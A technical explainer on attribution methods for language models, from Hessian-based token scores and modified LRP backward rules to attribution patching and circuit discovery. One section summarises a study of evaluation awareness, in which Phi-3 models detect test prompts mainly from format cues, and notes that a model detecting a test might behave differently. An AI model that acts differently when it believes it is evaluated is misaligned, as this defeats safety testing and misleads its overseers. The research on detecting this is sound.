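All the scopes use slopes at the input, so they can miss a token whose effect has levelled off. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to solve this with second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change. Their score for token i has three terms:

score of i = Mᵢ × (0.5 · Sᵢ + 0.5 · Iᵢ)

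- Mᵢ estimates how much information flows from the token to the predicted position, based on attention weights and the sizes of the vectors they carry. These values add up to 1 over all tokens.
- Sᵢ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. It comes from the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives.
- Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token.

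The argument for using curvature comes from a Taylor expansion. A function whose slope is zero at a point can still change over a finite distance, and a second-order term accounts for that change. The exact formula evaluates the second derivative at an unknown point within that distance, but HETA evaluates it at the input, where it may also be zero.

This happens on the worked network. At (1, 1), F is flat in every direction, so its second derivatives are 0, which makes Sᵢ 0. Masking either token alone leaves F at 1, so Iᵢ is also 0. HETA therefore gives both tokens a score of 0 whatever the value of Mᵢ, as gradient × input and single-token ablation do.

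The smooth function that Pramanik and colleagues use as an example, log(1 + exp(z)), has a similar problem. At z = −10 its slope and second derivative are both about 0.00005, yet the function rises by 0.69 between there and z = 0. The second derivative does help at a minimum, such as x² at x = 0, where the slope is 0 and the second derivative is 2. It is less useful for saturation, the main reason gradients fail in the examples so far.

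Pramanik and colleagues also say that the Hessian captures interactions between tokens, but their formula for Sᵢ uses only token i's own block of the Hessian. For f = x₁x₂, the second derivative with respect to each feature is 0, and the interaction appears only in the mixed derivative, which the formula leaves out.

In the paper's experiments, HETA outperformed nine other methods by wide margins. On one task with GPT-J 6B, it scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, which measures how the output responds when tokens are perturbed according to their attribution scores. The next best method scored 2.05. A later section covers the problems with using such measures on models that generate text.

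The alignment test results are harder to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs, each with an irrelevant story extract followed by a science passage and a question about that passage. Their metric, Dependent Sentence Attribution, rescales all scores to add up to 1, then subtracts the score on important tokens in the story from the score on important tokens in the science passage. HETA's scores are never negative, so this difference cannot exceed 1. The paper reports 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, so the published numbers must come from a different calculation than the one it defines.

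The design could also favour some methods, because the relevant passage always comes second. A method that gave higher scores to recent tokens would do well without identifying any evidence. Integrated gradients had negative results on all four models, which could be partly because it tends to give the first tokens higher scores when the baseline is zero.

### Which features of a prompt suggest a test?

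Some language models can detect when a prompt comes from an evaluation. This matters for safety testing because a model that detects a test might behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) used integrated gradients to find which parts of a prompt lead to this detection.

Singh and Chaudhary gave 300 prompts to two sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3 and asked the models whether each prompt came from an evaluation or from real use. They attributed the difference between the logits of the two answers, which avoids the shared-shift problem. They used a zero vector at every position as the baseline and 50 steps for the calculation. They then removed the scores for their own instructions and kept those for the text being judged.

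The top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. In the smaller model, much of that signal fell on features of the prompt's format. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that small models rely on a few surface features, while larger ones draw more on the whole context.

The zero baseline gave very high scores to the first tokens in LLaMA-3.2, which is a reason for caution here. If Phi-3 behaves similarly, some of the concentration may come from the path and not from how the model processes real prompts. The effect might also differ between the two model sizes. Removing the scores of the opening instructions would reduce it but might not eliminate it. Repeating the analysis with another baseline, or deleting the highest-scoring tokens, would help determine how much of the concentration comes from the path.

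Other results in the study support the same conclusion. Format and artificial-looking details made up 90% of the reasons the smaller model gave for its judgements and 60% of the larger model's, though such explanations may not reflect how a model decided. Rewriting test prompts in an everyday style changed the smaller model's judgement in 59.5% of cases and the larger model's in 48.0%. This doesn't confirm the scores of individual tokens, because the rewriting changed many words at once. The attribution experiment also used direct questions about evaluation, and a model that can answer them may not consider evaluation unprompted.

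### When an API gives no gradients

Companies often offer their models only through an API that accepts a prompt and returns text, so users can't access gradients, activations or attention weights. Ablation, sampled Shapley values and LIME still work if the API also returns the log-probability of text that the user supplies, but they require many calls.

If the API returns only text, the user has to compare samples. Most models choose tokens partly at random, so two answers may differ even when the prompt stays the same. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with this as follows:

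1. Sample several answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace one token with another that has a similar embedding, and sample several answers to the new prompt.
3. Convert all the answers into vectors that represent their meaning.
4. Test whether the two groups of answers differ by more than answers to the same prompt do.
5. Repeat for other similar tokens and average the results, then move on to the next token.

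Because the replacements are close in meaning, the result measures sensitivity to the token, much like a gradient norm, rather than the contribution of the token's presence. Sensitivity can still reveal faults. In one example, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the name of the person involved, which should have been irrelevant. However, the procedure takes about 10,000 calls for a 100-token prompt with five replacements per token and 20 answers per replacement.

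In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) move most of this cost to a training phase. They collect prompts and answers from the target model and train a much smaller network to recognise which prompts and answers belong together. They then use this network to help train a second one, which selects the prompt sentences most relevant to a given sentence of the answer. Once trained, the second network needs no further calls to the API.

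For GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model available only through an API, Rezaee and colleagues compared the method's selections with ratings of the same sentences by five language models. The method's top choice was among a rater's highest-rated sentences in 64% to 75% of cases. This shows that the selections are plausible, but the raters, like the method, had no access to GPT-4o mini's internal workings. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, since it learns which sentences tend to go together. Testing whether a selected sentence influenced the answer still requires removing it and querying the model again.

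## From 2019: backward rules rewritten for transformers

Gradient × input can be badly wrong in a transformer even when no neuron has saturated. The errors come from three operations: multiplication of two computed quantities, normalisation and softmax. Researchers had begun to adapt LRP to transformers by 2019, and later work added backward rules for these three operations.

### Products count twice

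For each pair of positions, an attention head multiplies a query vector by a key vector. It later multiplies its attention weights by value vectors, which carry the information that the head moves. Many recent models also have gated MLP blocks, which multiply two vectors computed from the same input. For any product y = g · u, the gradient × input scores of the two factors add up to

g · ∂y/∂g + u · ∂y/∂u = gu + ug = 2y

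Gradient × input credits each factor in a product with the whole product. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with single numbers. An input X = 3 produces a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, so their product is 180. Setting X to 0 lowers the product by 180. The slope at X = 3 is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so gradient × input gives 3 × 120 = 360, twice the actual drop.

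The error grows with depth. If a later layer squares this product, gradient × input gives four times the true change. A route through many products therefore gets more credit than a route through none.

### Scores over a normalised stream add up to zero

Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block, and once more before the final matrix computes the logits. Let r be the stream at that last point. Multiplying r by a positive number c changes its size but not its direction, and normalisation undoes the change, so F(cr) = F(r). Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives

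Σₖ rₖ · ∂F/∂rₖ = 0

The left side is the sum of the gradient × input scores over the stream, so they cancel however large the logit is.

For example, let r = (3, 4) and let the logit be the first entry divided by the length of r, which is 3/5 = 0.6. The slopes are 0.128 and −0.096, so the scores are 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. The stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the blocks, so the scores for their direct contributions to the logit also add up to zero.

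The argument leaves out a small constant ε that programs add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) includes it and shows that a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the total survives each normalisation. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this fraction is about one millionth.

### Softmax hides positions that can replace each other

The product of a query and a key measures how well two positions match. Softmax turns the matches a into attention weights s, which add up to 1. If gₖ is the slope of F with respect to weight k, the chain rule gives the slope for match j:

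∂F/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When the positions with large weights all carry similar information, their g values are nearly equal, so the differences are close to zero. The remaining positions have tiny weights, so they add little to the sum.

Suppose a head has matches of (5, 5, 0) and value vectors of a single number each, (1, 1, 0):

| Change | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.498, 0.498, 0.003) | 0.997 |
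| Suppress the first position | (0, 0.993, 0.007) | 0.993 |
| Suppress the first two positions | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The slope for the first match is only 0.0017, although the first two positions together account for the entire output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It resembles the worked network, where either token is enough, and ablating one position at a time also fails to detect it. They searched for self-repair among the most important attention weights of several language models and found it in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset.

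### The replacement rules

| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant. |
| Product of two computed quantities | Pass on half the gradient to each factor. |
| Activation function f(z) | Use f(z)/z instead of the slope f′(z). |
| Attention, simple version | Treat the attention weights as constants. |
| Attention, full version | Halve the gradient at each product, and approximate softmax by a straight line. |

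Holding the divisor at 5 gives the stream (3, 4) scores of 0.6 and 0, which add up to the logit. Halving the gradient in the query and key example gives 180, the true change.

The activation rule matters for functions such as GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that many language models use. At z = −1, GELU returns −0.16 and has a slope of −0.08. Gradient × input gives −1 × −0.08 = 0.08, which has the wrong sign. Replacing the slope with f(z)/z gives a score of −0.16, the same as the output.

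These rules don't help on the worked network. It has no products, normalisation or attention, and the activation rule changes nothing for a ReLU, so the tokens still score (0, 0).

### Early versions

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to the transformer to score attention heads, and stopped the backward pass at the layer of interest. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) used LRP in translation models to compare the contributions of the source sentence and the words already translated. The softmax rule in *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) approximates the function by a straight line at the actual input and divides the leftover constant equally among the matches, so that no relevance is lost.

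This can make the scores extremely large. A match of exactly 0 may receive relevance, which the next rule then divides by the match plus a small stabiliser. With a relevance of 0.01 and a stabiliser of 10⁻⁶, the result is 10,000. When Achtibat and colleagues applied equal sharing to a question about Mount Everest, relevance values reached about 10¹⁵ in size, while those from their own method stayed between −4 and 4. This is good evidence against using equal sharing in large language models, but it doesn't show that it failed in the smaller translation models.

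Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) combined attention weights with gradients and LRP relevance. In a second paper that year, they dropped the LRP relevance. Their simplified method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative results to 0, averages over the heads, and combines the layers by matrix multiplication. Because it discards the negative results, it can't show that a token opposed the prediction.

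### Ali and colleagues: treat the weights and the divisor as constants

Ali and colleagues proposed treating attention weights and divisors as constants when computing gradients. In most software, this takes one extra command wherever such a quantity appears, telling the program not to differentiate it. The user then runs ordinary gradient × input, which is usually slightly faster because there is less to differentiate.

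To test the scores, they started from a text with every token replaced by "unknown" and restored the real tokens, highest score first. They measured the average probability of the correct class along the way, so higher numbers are better:

| Method | Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| Chefer and colleagues, simplified method | 0.872 | 0.821 |
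| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.911 | 0.855 |
| Constant divisors only | 0.935 | 0.907 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from holding the divisors constant. Holding the attention weights constant alone slightly lowered the result on IMDB. It also removes the queries and keys from the explanation, so a token that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere gets no credit for that.

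### AttnLRP: send relevance through the softmax too

AttnLRP keeps the constant divisors but also passes relevance to the queries and keys. At the product of attention weights and values, half the relevance goes to each side. The relevance of the weights then continues through softmax by the rule

relevance of match i = aᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ is the relevance of attention weight i. A hidden constant absorbs whatever is left over. Achtibat and colleagues justify the constant by pointing out that softmax over N positions returns 1/N for each even when every match is 0.

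This rule uses the ordinary slope of softmax, so it doesn't solve the self-repair problem. In the example with matches of (5, 5, 0), the output has a relevance of 0.997. Half goes to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. Of the weights' half, only about 0.008 reaches the matches, and the hidden constant absorbs the rest. If the weights are treated as constants, the two value vectors receive the full 0.997.

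Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 2 7B by replacing tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measuring the area between the two curves. On question answering, they counted how often the highest-scoring token was part of the annotated answer.

| Method | Area, IMDB | Area, Wikipedia | Answer found, Mixtral 8x7B | Answer found, Flan-T5-XL |
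|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Chefer and colleagues, simplified method | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| Ali and colleagues | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

AttnLRP did best or tied for best in every column. On Mixtral, it beat the method of Ali and colleagues by a large margin. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this gap to the softmax and products that Mixtral also uses to route tokens through separate expert blocks, so the gap isn't evidence for the softmax rule in attention specifically. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations of the older method also had no LRP rule for the activation functions in MLP blocks.

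The same backward pass scores every hidden neuron. The small model Phi-1.5 continued the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and one of the top-scoring neurons was usually active on text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron, which they had found with a prompt about sugar. The model then placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the second neuron promotes words about sweets, but because they changed both neurons at once, it can't show how much the first one contributed to "Arctic".

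### GIM: a softer softmax for the backward pass

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), the method of Edin and colleagues, treats divisors as constants, halves the gradient at products and adds a new rule for self-repair. The forward pass stays the same. For the backward pass, the program divides the matches by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the attention weights, which become more even, at (0.480, 0.480, 0.039) in the example. The third position carries different information and now has a larger weight, so the slope for the first match rises from 0.0017 to about 0.019, or half that if the program also divides the slope by the temperature. The slope is no longer close to zero, but it is still far below the joint effect of the first two positions.

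On yes/no questions from the BoolQ dataset, Edin and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's confidence falls when the highest-scoring tokens are missing. For Llama-3.2 1B it was 0.18 with gradient × input, 0.66 with AttnLRP and 0.69 with GIM. They also removed one rule at a time:

| Rules | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
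| All three | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Without constant divisors | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Without halving | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Without the temperature | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The temperature, GIM's only new rule, made little difference here. It helped more in some other cases, such as hate speech detection with Qwen-2.5 3B, where removing it lowered comprehensiveness from 0.63 to 0.50. Self-repair is common, but correcting for it seems to affect token scores less than the two older rules do.

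Edin and colleagues describe halving as an oversimplification. It assumes that a change affects both factors, but the output of one attention head might affect only the query. In their example, setting the query to 0 and leaving the key at 15 lowers the product by 180. The plain gradient predicts this drop correctly, while the halved gradient predicts a drop of 90.

Halving the gradient is also exact only when the input is compared with zero, so the right rule depends on how far the input moves. If X falls from 3 to 2.9, for example, the product falls by 11.8, while the plain gradient predicts a fall of 12 and the halved gradient a fall of 6.

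They raise a similar doubt about the temperature. It is useful when a change affects all the interchangeable positions at once, but the small ordinary slope is correct when a change affects only one of them.

### RelP: predicting the effect of patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, apply these rules to components instead of tokens. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in output. Attribution patching estimates this change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with the result of the modified backward pass, ρ:

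score = (activation on the other prompt − activation on the original prompt) · ρ

Jafari and colleagues treated divisors as constants and used f(z)/z for activation functions. They halved the gradient only in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, the two model families in their study with gated MLP blocks. They used no special rule for attention.

Their test consisted of 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Tom". The other prompt swapped the names. The target was the difference between the logits of the two names. The table shows how well each estimate correlated with the effect of activation patching, where 1 is perfect:

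| Model | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, gradient | Attention outputs, RelP | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
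| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP did better than the plain gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where the plain gradient was already nearly perfect. The gain was largest for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the plain gradient was useless. Most gains for attention outputs were small, and Jafari and colleagues suggest more careful rules for attention might help.

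The weakest results came from Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. RelP still beat the gradient there, but its correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 would leave many components in the wrong order. The comparison also covers only one task with a few sentence patterns. And correlation doesn't measure scale, so it wouldn't show if all the scores were half as large as they should be.

RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, the same as attribution patching, however many components the user scores. Activation patching takes a separate forward pass for each component. In another experiment, on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found components about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps.

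### What the rules give up

People choose these rules by hand, and Arora and colleagues group AttnLRP, GIM and RelP together as manual modifications of backpropagation. A new architecture may need new rules, and some rules have settings to tune. Achtibat and colleagues needed another rule, with an adjustable parameter, for the linear layers of image transformers. Edin and colleagues chose GIM's temperature from Gemma-2 2B results on two datasets they also used in their evaluation, which may have slightly favoured GIM on those datasets.

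The scores also no longer describe the model's slope. For the stream (3, 4), a constant divisor gives the second entry a score of 0. Yet setting that entry to 0 would raise the logit from 0.6 to 1, because the length of the stream would fall from 5 to 3. The plain gradient gave this entry a negative score, which had the right sign. The constant divisor makes the scores add up to the logit by ignoring this effect, so checking their sum can't reveal the omission.

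Two networks that compute the same function can also still receive different scores, as they could with some older versions of LRP. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this for AttnLRP's product rule with the function x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
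| AttnLRP, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ablation of one input | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The rule divides relevance equally at each multiplication, so the factor multiplied in last gets half the total. Treating the expression as a single product of three factors would give each factor 8, but the program would have to recognise that structure.

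You and colleagues confirmed the effect in small digit classifiers that use attention without softmax. Such a network gives the same output whether it multiplies queries by keys first or keys by values first, but the attributions differed. Ordinary attention applies softmax between the two products, which fixes the order, so this ambiguity doesn't arise there. You and colleagues suspect that other rearrangements could still affect the scores.

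### Should causal tests decide?

The usual defence of these scores is that they are meant to predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input. If RelP predicts the effect of patching an MLP block with a correlation of 0.956 and the true gradient does so with a correlation of 0.006, then someone looking for important blocks gains little from using a true derivative. Arora and colleagues make a similar argument for their own method, which learns to rank components by directly optimising how well the model works when it keeps only the top ones. They prefer to state the task and optimise for it rather than accept whatever a set of axioms determines.

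This is a strong argument when the test matches the intended use, but different causal tests can favour different rules. You et al. compared AttnLRP with the method of Ali et al. on BERT sentiment classifiers. AttnLRP did better on tests that remove or restore tokens cumulatively, but the older method agreed better with the effect of removing one token at a time. Treating attention weights as constant helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be better in the early ones. Closer agreement with single removals isn't always better, because they miss positions that can replace each other.

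Causal tests can also fail to single out one best method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored the components of five language models with both RelP and a form of attribution patching that averages gradients as integrated gradients does. Both methods had done well in earlier causal tests, but their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.36.

Someone using RelP on a new model can check its scores by patching a sample of components directly, at one forward pass each, and comparing the measured changes with the scores. The sample should include both high-scoring and low-scoring components, or the check would miss those that the rules wrongly score near zero.

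## From 2023: attribution patching and the search for circuits

Activation patching changes a component and measures the result, so researchers commonly use it as the standard for judging cheaper component scores. It compares two prompts that differ in one important detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains it with the task of finding an indirect object. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave the bag to" instead, so the continuation should be "John". The target is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The procedure is:

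1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace one activation with its stored value.
3. Measure how far the target moves toward its value on the clean prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next activation.

Nanda did this with the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. In the early layers, the only position that mattered was that of the second subject, where the prompts differ. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. The experiment shows where the model holds information about the second subject, but not what the model computes from it. It also can't show how the model determines that the next word should be a name, because a name should come next in both prompts.

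Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants and little consensus on how to choose between them. One choice is which direction to patch. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary. In the worked network, if the clean input is (1, 1) and the corrupted input is (0, 0), restoring either token raises F from 0 to 1, so each is sufficient. Removing either token from the clean input leaves F at 1, so neither is necessary.

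Each measurement takes a forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Patching every neuron separately takes far more. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

### One gradient for every patch

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Let M(a) be the target as a function of one component's activation, with the rest of the input fixed. If a is the activation in the run being patched and a′ is the activation from the other prompt, then

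effect of patching = M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

with the slope taken at a. This is the first-order Taylor estimate again. Layer gradient × activation uses the same formula with a baseline of zero, whereas here the second prompt supplies the baseline. The sign is reversed because patching measures the change when the baseline value replaces the original one.

Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. Nanda estimates that this is 30,000 times faster than activation patching in the GPT-2 XL example. The scores add up within a layer, so an attention block's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Adding scores across layers would count some routes twice, as with conductance.

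In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP block. A linear estimate works best for small changes, and one head's output is usually small compared with the whole stream. Replacing the whole stream at one position is a large change, and the normalisation that follows is nonlinear.

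Nanda recommends attribution patching as a filter. Researchers can score every component with it, then apply activation patching to the highest-scoring ones. The second step catches components whose scores were too high, but it misses important components that scored near zero because it doesn't test them.

### A patch across a kink

The worked network shows how an important component can get a score of zero. Take the input (1, 0.5), where x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 and F = 1. Replacing the first token with 0 brings the sum to 0.5 and F to 0.5. The methods give:

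| Method | Change in F |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | −0.5 |
| Gradient at the original input | 0 |
| Gradient at the input after replacement | −1 |
| Average gradient between the two | −0.5 |
| Gradient at the original input, with a second-order correction | 0 |

At the original input, F is flat, so the slope is 0 and the token appears irrelevant. After the replacement, the slope is 1, and extending it over the full distance of 1 gives twice the true effect. F is flat for half of the distance and has a slope of 1 for the other half, so the average slope of 0.5 gives the correct effect. The second derivative is 0 on both straight parts, so adding it to the estimate changes nothing, even though F has a kink elsewhere on the path.

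As with the knowledge neurons, the average is exact because only one component changes along the path. Activation patching gives the same number with one forward pass, so averaging saves computation only when the same backward passes can be used for many components.

### AtP*: two repairs for missed components

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for important components that attribution patching misses. They found two common causes of these misses, proposed a fix for each, and called the improved method AtP*.

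The first cause is saturated attention. If only one key changes, the attention weight of its position follows a sigmoid curve, which is flat at both ends. Suppose the weight is 0.998 on the original prompt and the patch moves the input of the sigmoid from 6 to −2. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.02. The weight actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12.

Kramár and colleagues avoid this by computing the softmax exactly and using a linear estimate only for what follows. For a query, the steps are:

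1. Run the model on the second prompt and store its queries.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store the keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the new query with the original keys to get the new attention weights.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by the slope of the target with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

Keys need a similar calculation. Together, the calculations for all queries and keys take less compute than two extra forward passes. They do not solve the self-repair problem, because patching only one of two interchangeable positions really does have almost no effect.

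The second cause is cancellation. A component can raise the target directly while also causing a later layer to lower it. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and an effect of −0.9 through a later layer, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient estimates the second effect as −1, the two effects cancel and the score is 0.

The repair, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and computes the score again:

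| Blocked layer | Estimate |
|---|---|
| First, which contains the component | 0 |
| Second | 1 |
| Third | 1 − 1 = 0 |

GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one, which gives 1/2 here. This is a poor estimate of the true effect of 0.1, but it makes the component a candidate for activation patching again. GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer.

Kramár and colleagues tested both repairs on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects and confirm them by activation patching. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than patching components in random order or in groups, and AtP* needed fewer still. In one of the tests, most of the improvement for attention components came from the exact softmax. GradDrop recovered a few important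 neurons on single pairs of prompts, but it helped less when the scores covered many pairs, because cancellation usually depends on the particular prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend plain attribution patching for neurons scored over many pairs.

They also give a way to check for components that a ranking has missed. They patch random groups of the remaining components and compare the groups that include a given component with those that don't. If the average effects are similar, that component's own effect is probably small, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on it. The test assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, so it is least reliable for components that can replace each other. The study measured only how well the methods ranked components, not whether the scores matched the size of their effects.

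### From components to edges

Researchers look for circuits, small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour, because a ranking of components does not show how they work together. They usually draw a circuit as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges. To patch an edge from component u to component v, they change what v receives from u and leave u's other connections unchanged.

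The residual stream makes edges easy to score. Before normalisation, the input of v is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, and u's output is one term of that sum. The estimate is therefore

score of edge u → v = (output of u on the second prompt − output of u on the first) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

One backward pass gives the slope for every v, so the only remaining step is multiplication. Even GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately. Patching them one by one would take one forward pass per edge.

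Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced this method, edge attribution patching, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). They scored every edge and removed the lowest-scoring ones. They report that this outperformed the existing automated methods, which used activation patching.

A rough estimate could beat methods based on exact effects because finding a circuit means removing many edges together, and an exact score covers only one removal. Both kinds of method can fail for this reason. In the worked network at (1, 1), for example, each token has a score of 0, but removing both on that basis would lower F from 1 to 0.

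Hanna and colleagues (2024) combined edge scores with integrated gradients, in a method known as EAP-IG. It works as follows:

1. Move the input embeddings in a straight line from one prompt to the other.
2. At several points on the line, run a backward pass and record the slope for every component's input.
3. Average the slopes and multiply them by the same differences in output as before.

The number of passes depends on the number of steps, not the number of edges. On the worked network, the method gives each token a score with an absolute value of 0.5, so neither token looks irrelevant any more. The path is also less artificial than one that starts from zero vectors. Nanda's two prompts, for example, differ in a single word, so only that word's embedding changes along the path.

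The scores no longer have to add up, however, because the method averages slopes along the path of the input but multiplies them by the full change in each activation. Suppose again that the output of the worked network were h₁ × h₂, which equals 2 at (1, 1):

| Method | Contribution of h₁ | Contribution of h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conductance | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
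| Average slope × full change | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Arora and colleagues use this last formula for their integrated-gradients comparison, so the gap also applies to scores for single components. The gap may not matter to someone who needs only a ranking. Instability may be a more serious problem. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study by Méloux and colleagues in which EAP-IG's results changed with the prompts and settings.

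### Measuring the error with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang also tried to predict when attribution patching will be wrong. If δ = a′ − a is the change in a component's activation, the Taylor expansion gives

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. If the second derivatives change smoothly along the path, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how fast they can change. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate:

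R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

A value near 0 suggests the estimate is accurate, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the second-order term to the estimate gives a one-step correction. For large changes, the method divides the path into K equal steps and applies the correction at the start of each.

Take M(a) = a³ and a change from 1 to 2, for which the true effect is 7:

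| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3 | 3 |
| One-step correction | 3 + 3 | 6 |
| Two steps | 2.25 + 4.5 | 6.75 |

The reliability score is 3/3 = 1, which correctly indicates a large error. Doubling the number of steps reduced the remaining error from 1 to 0.25. In general, the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

This guarantee requires a smooth function. For the patch from (1, 0.5) in the worked network, R is undefined because the estimate is 0, and the one-step correction is also 0. Five steps give slopes of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the estimate becomes −0.4. The second derivative is 0 at all five points, so the improvement comes entirely from using slopes at several points. The models that Zhang and Wang tested use smooth activation functions, but a smooth curve with a sharp bend can cause similar problems.

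They measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name-swap task, the two prompts differ as in Nanda's example. In the factual task, a random word replaces one word of a factual statement. These are some of the results, in order of model size for each task:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
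|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, name swap | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
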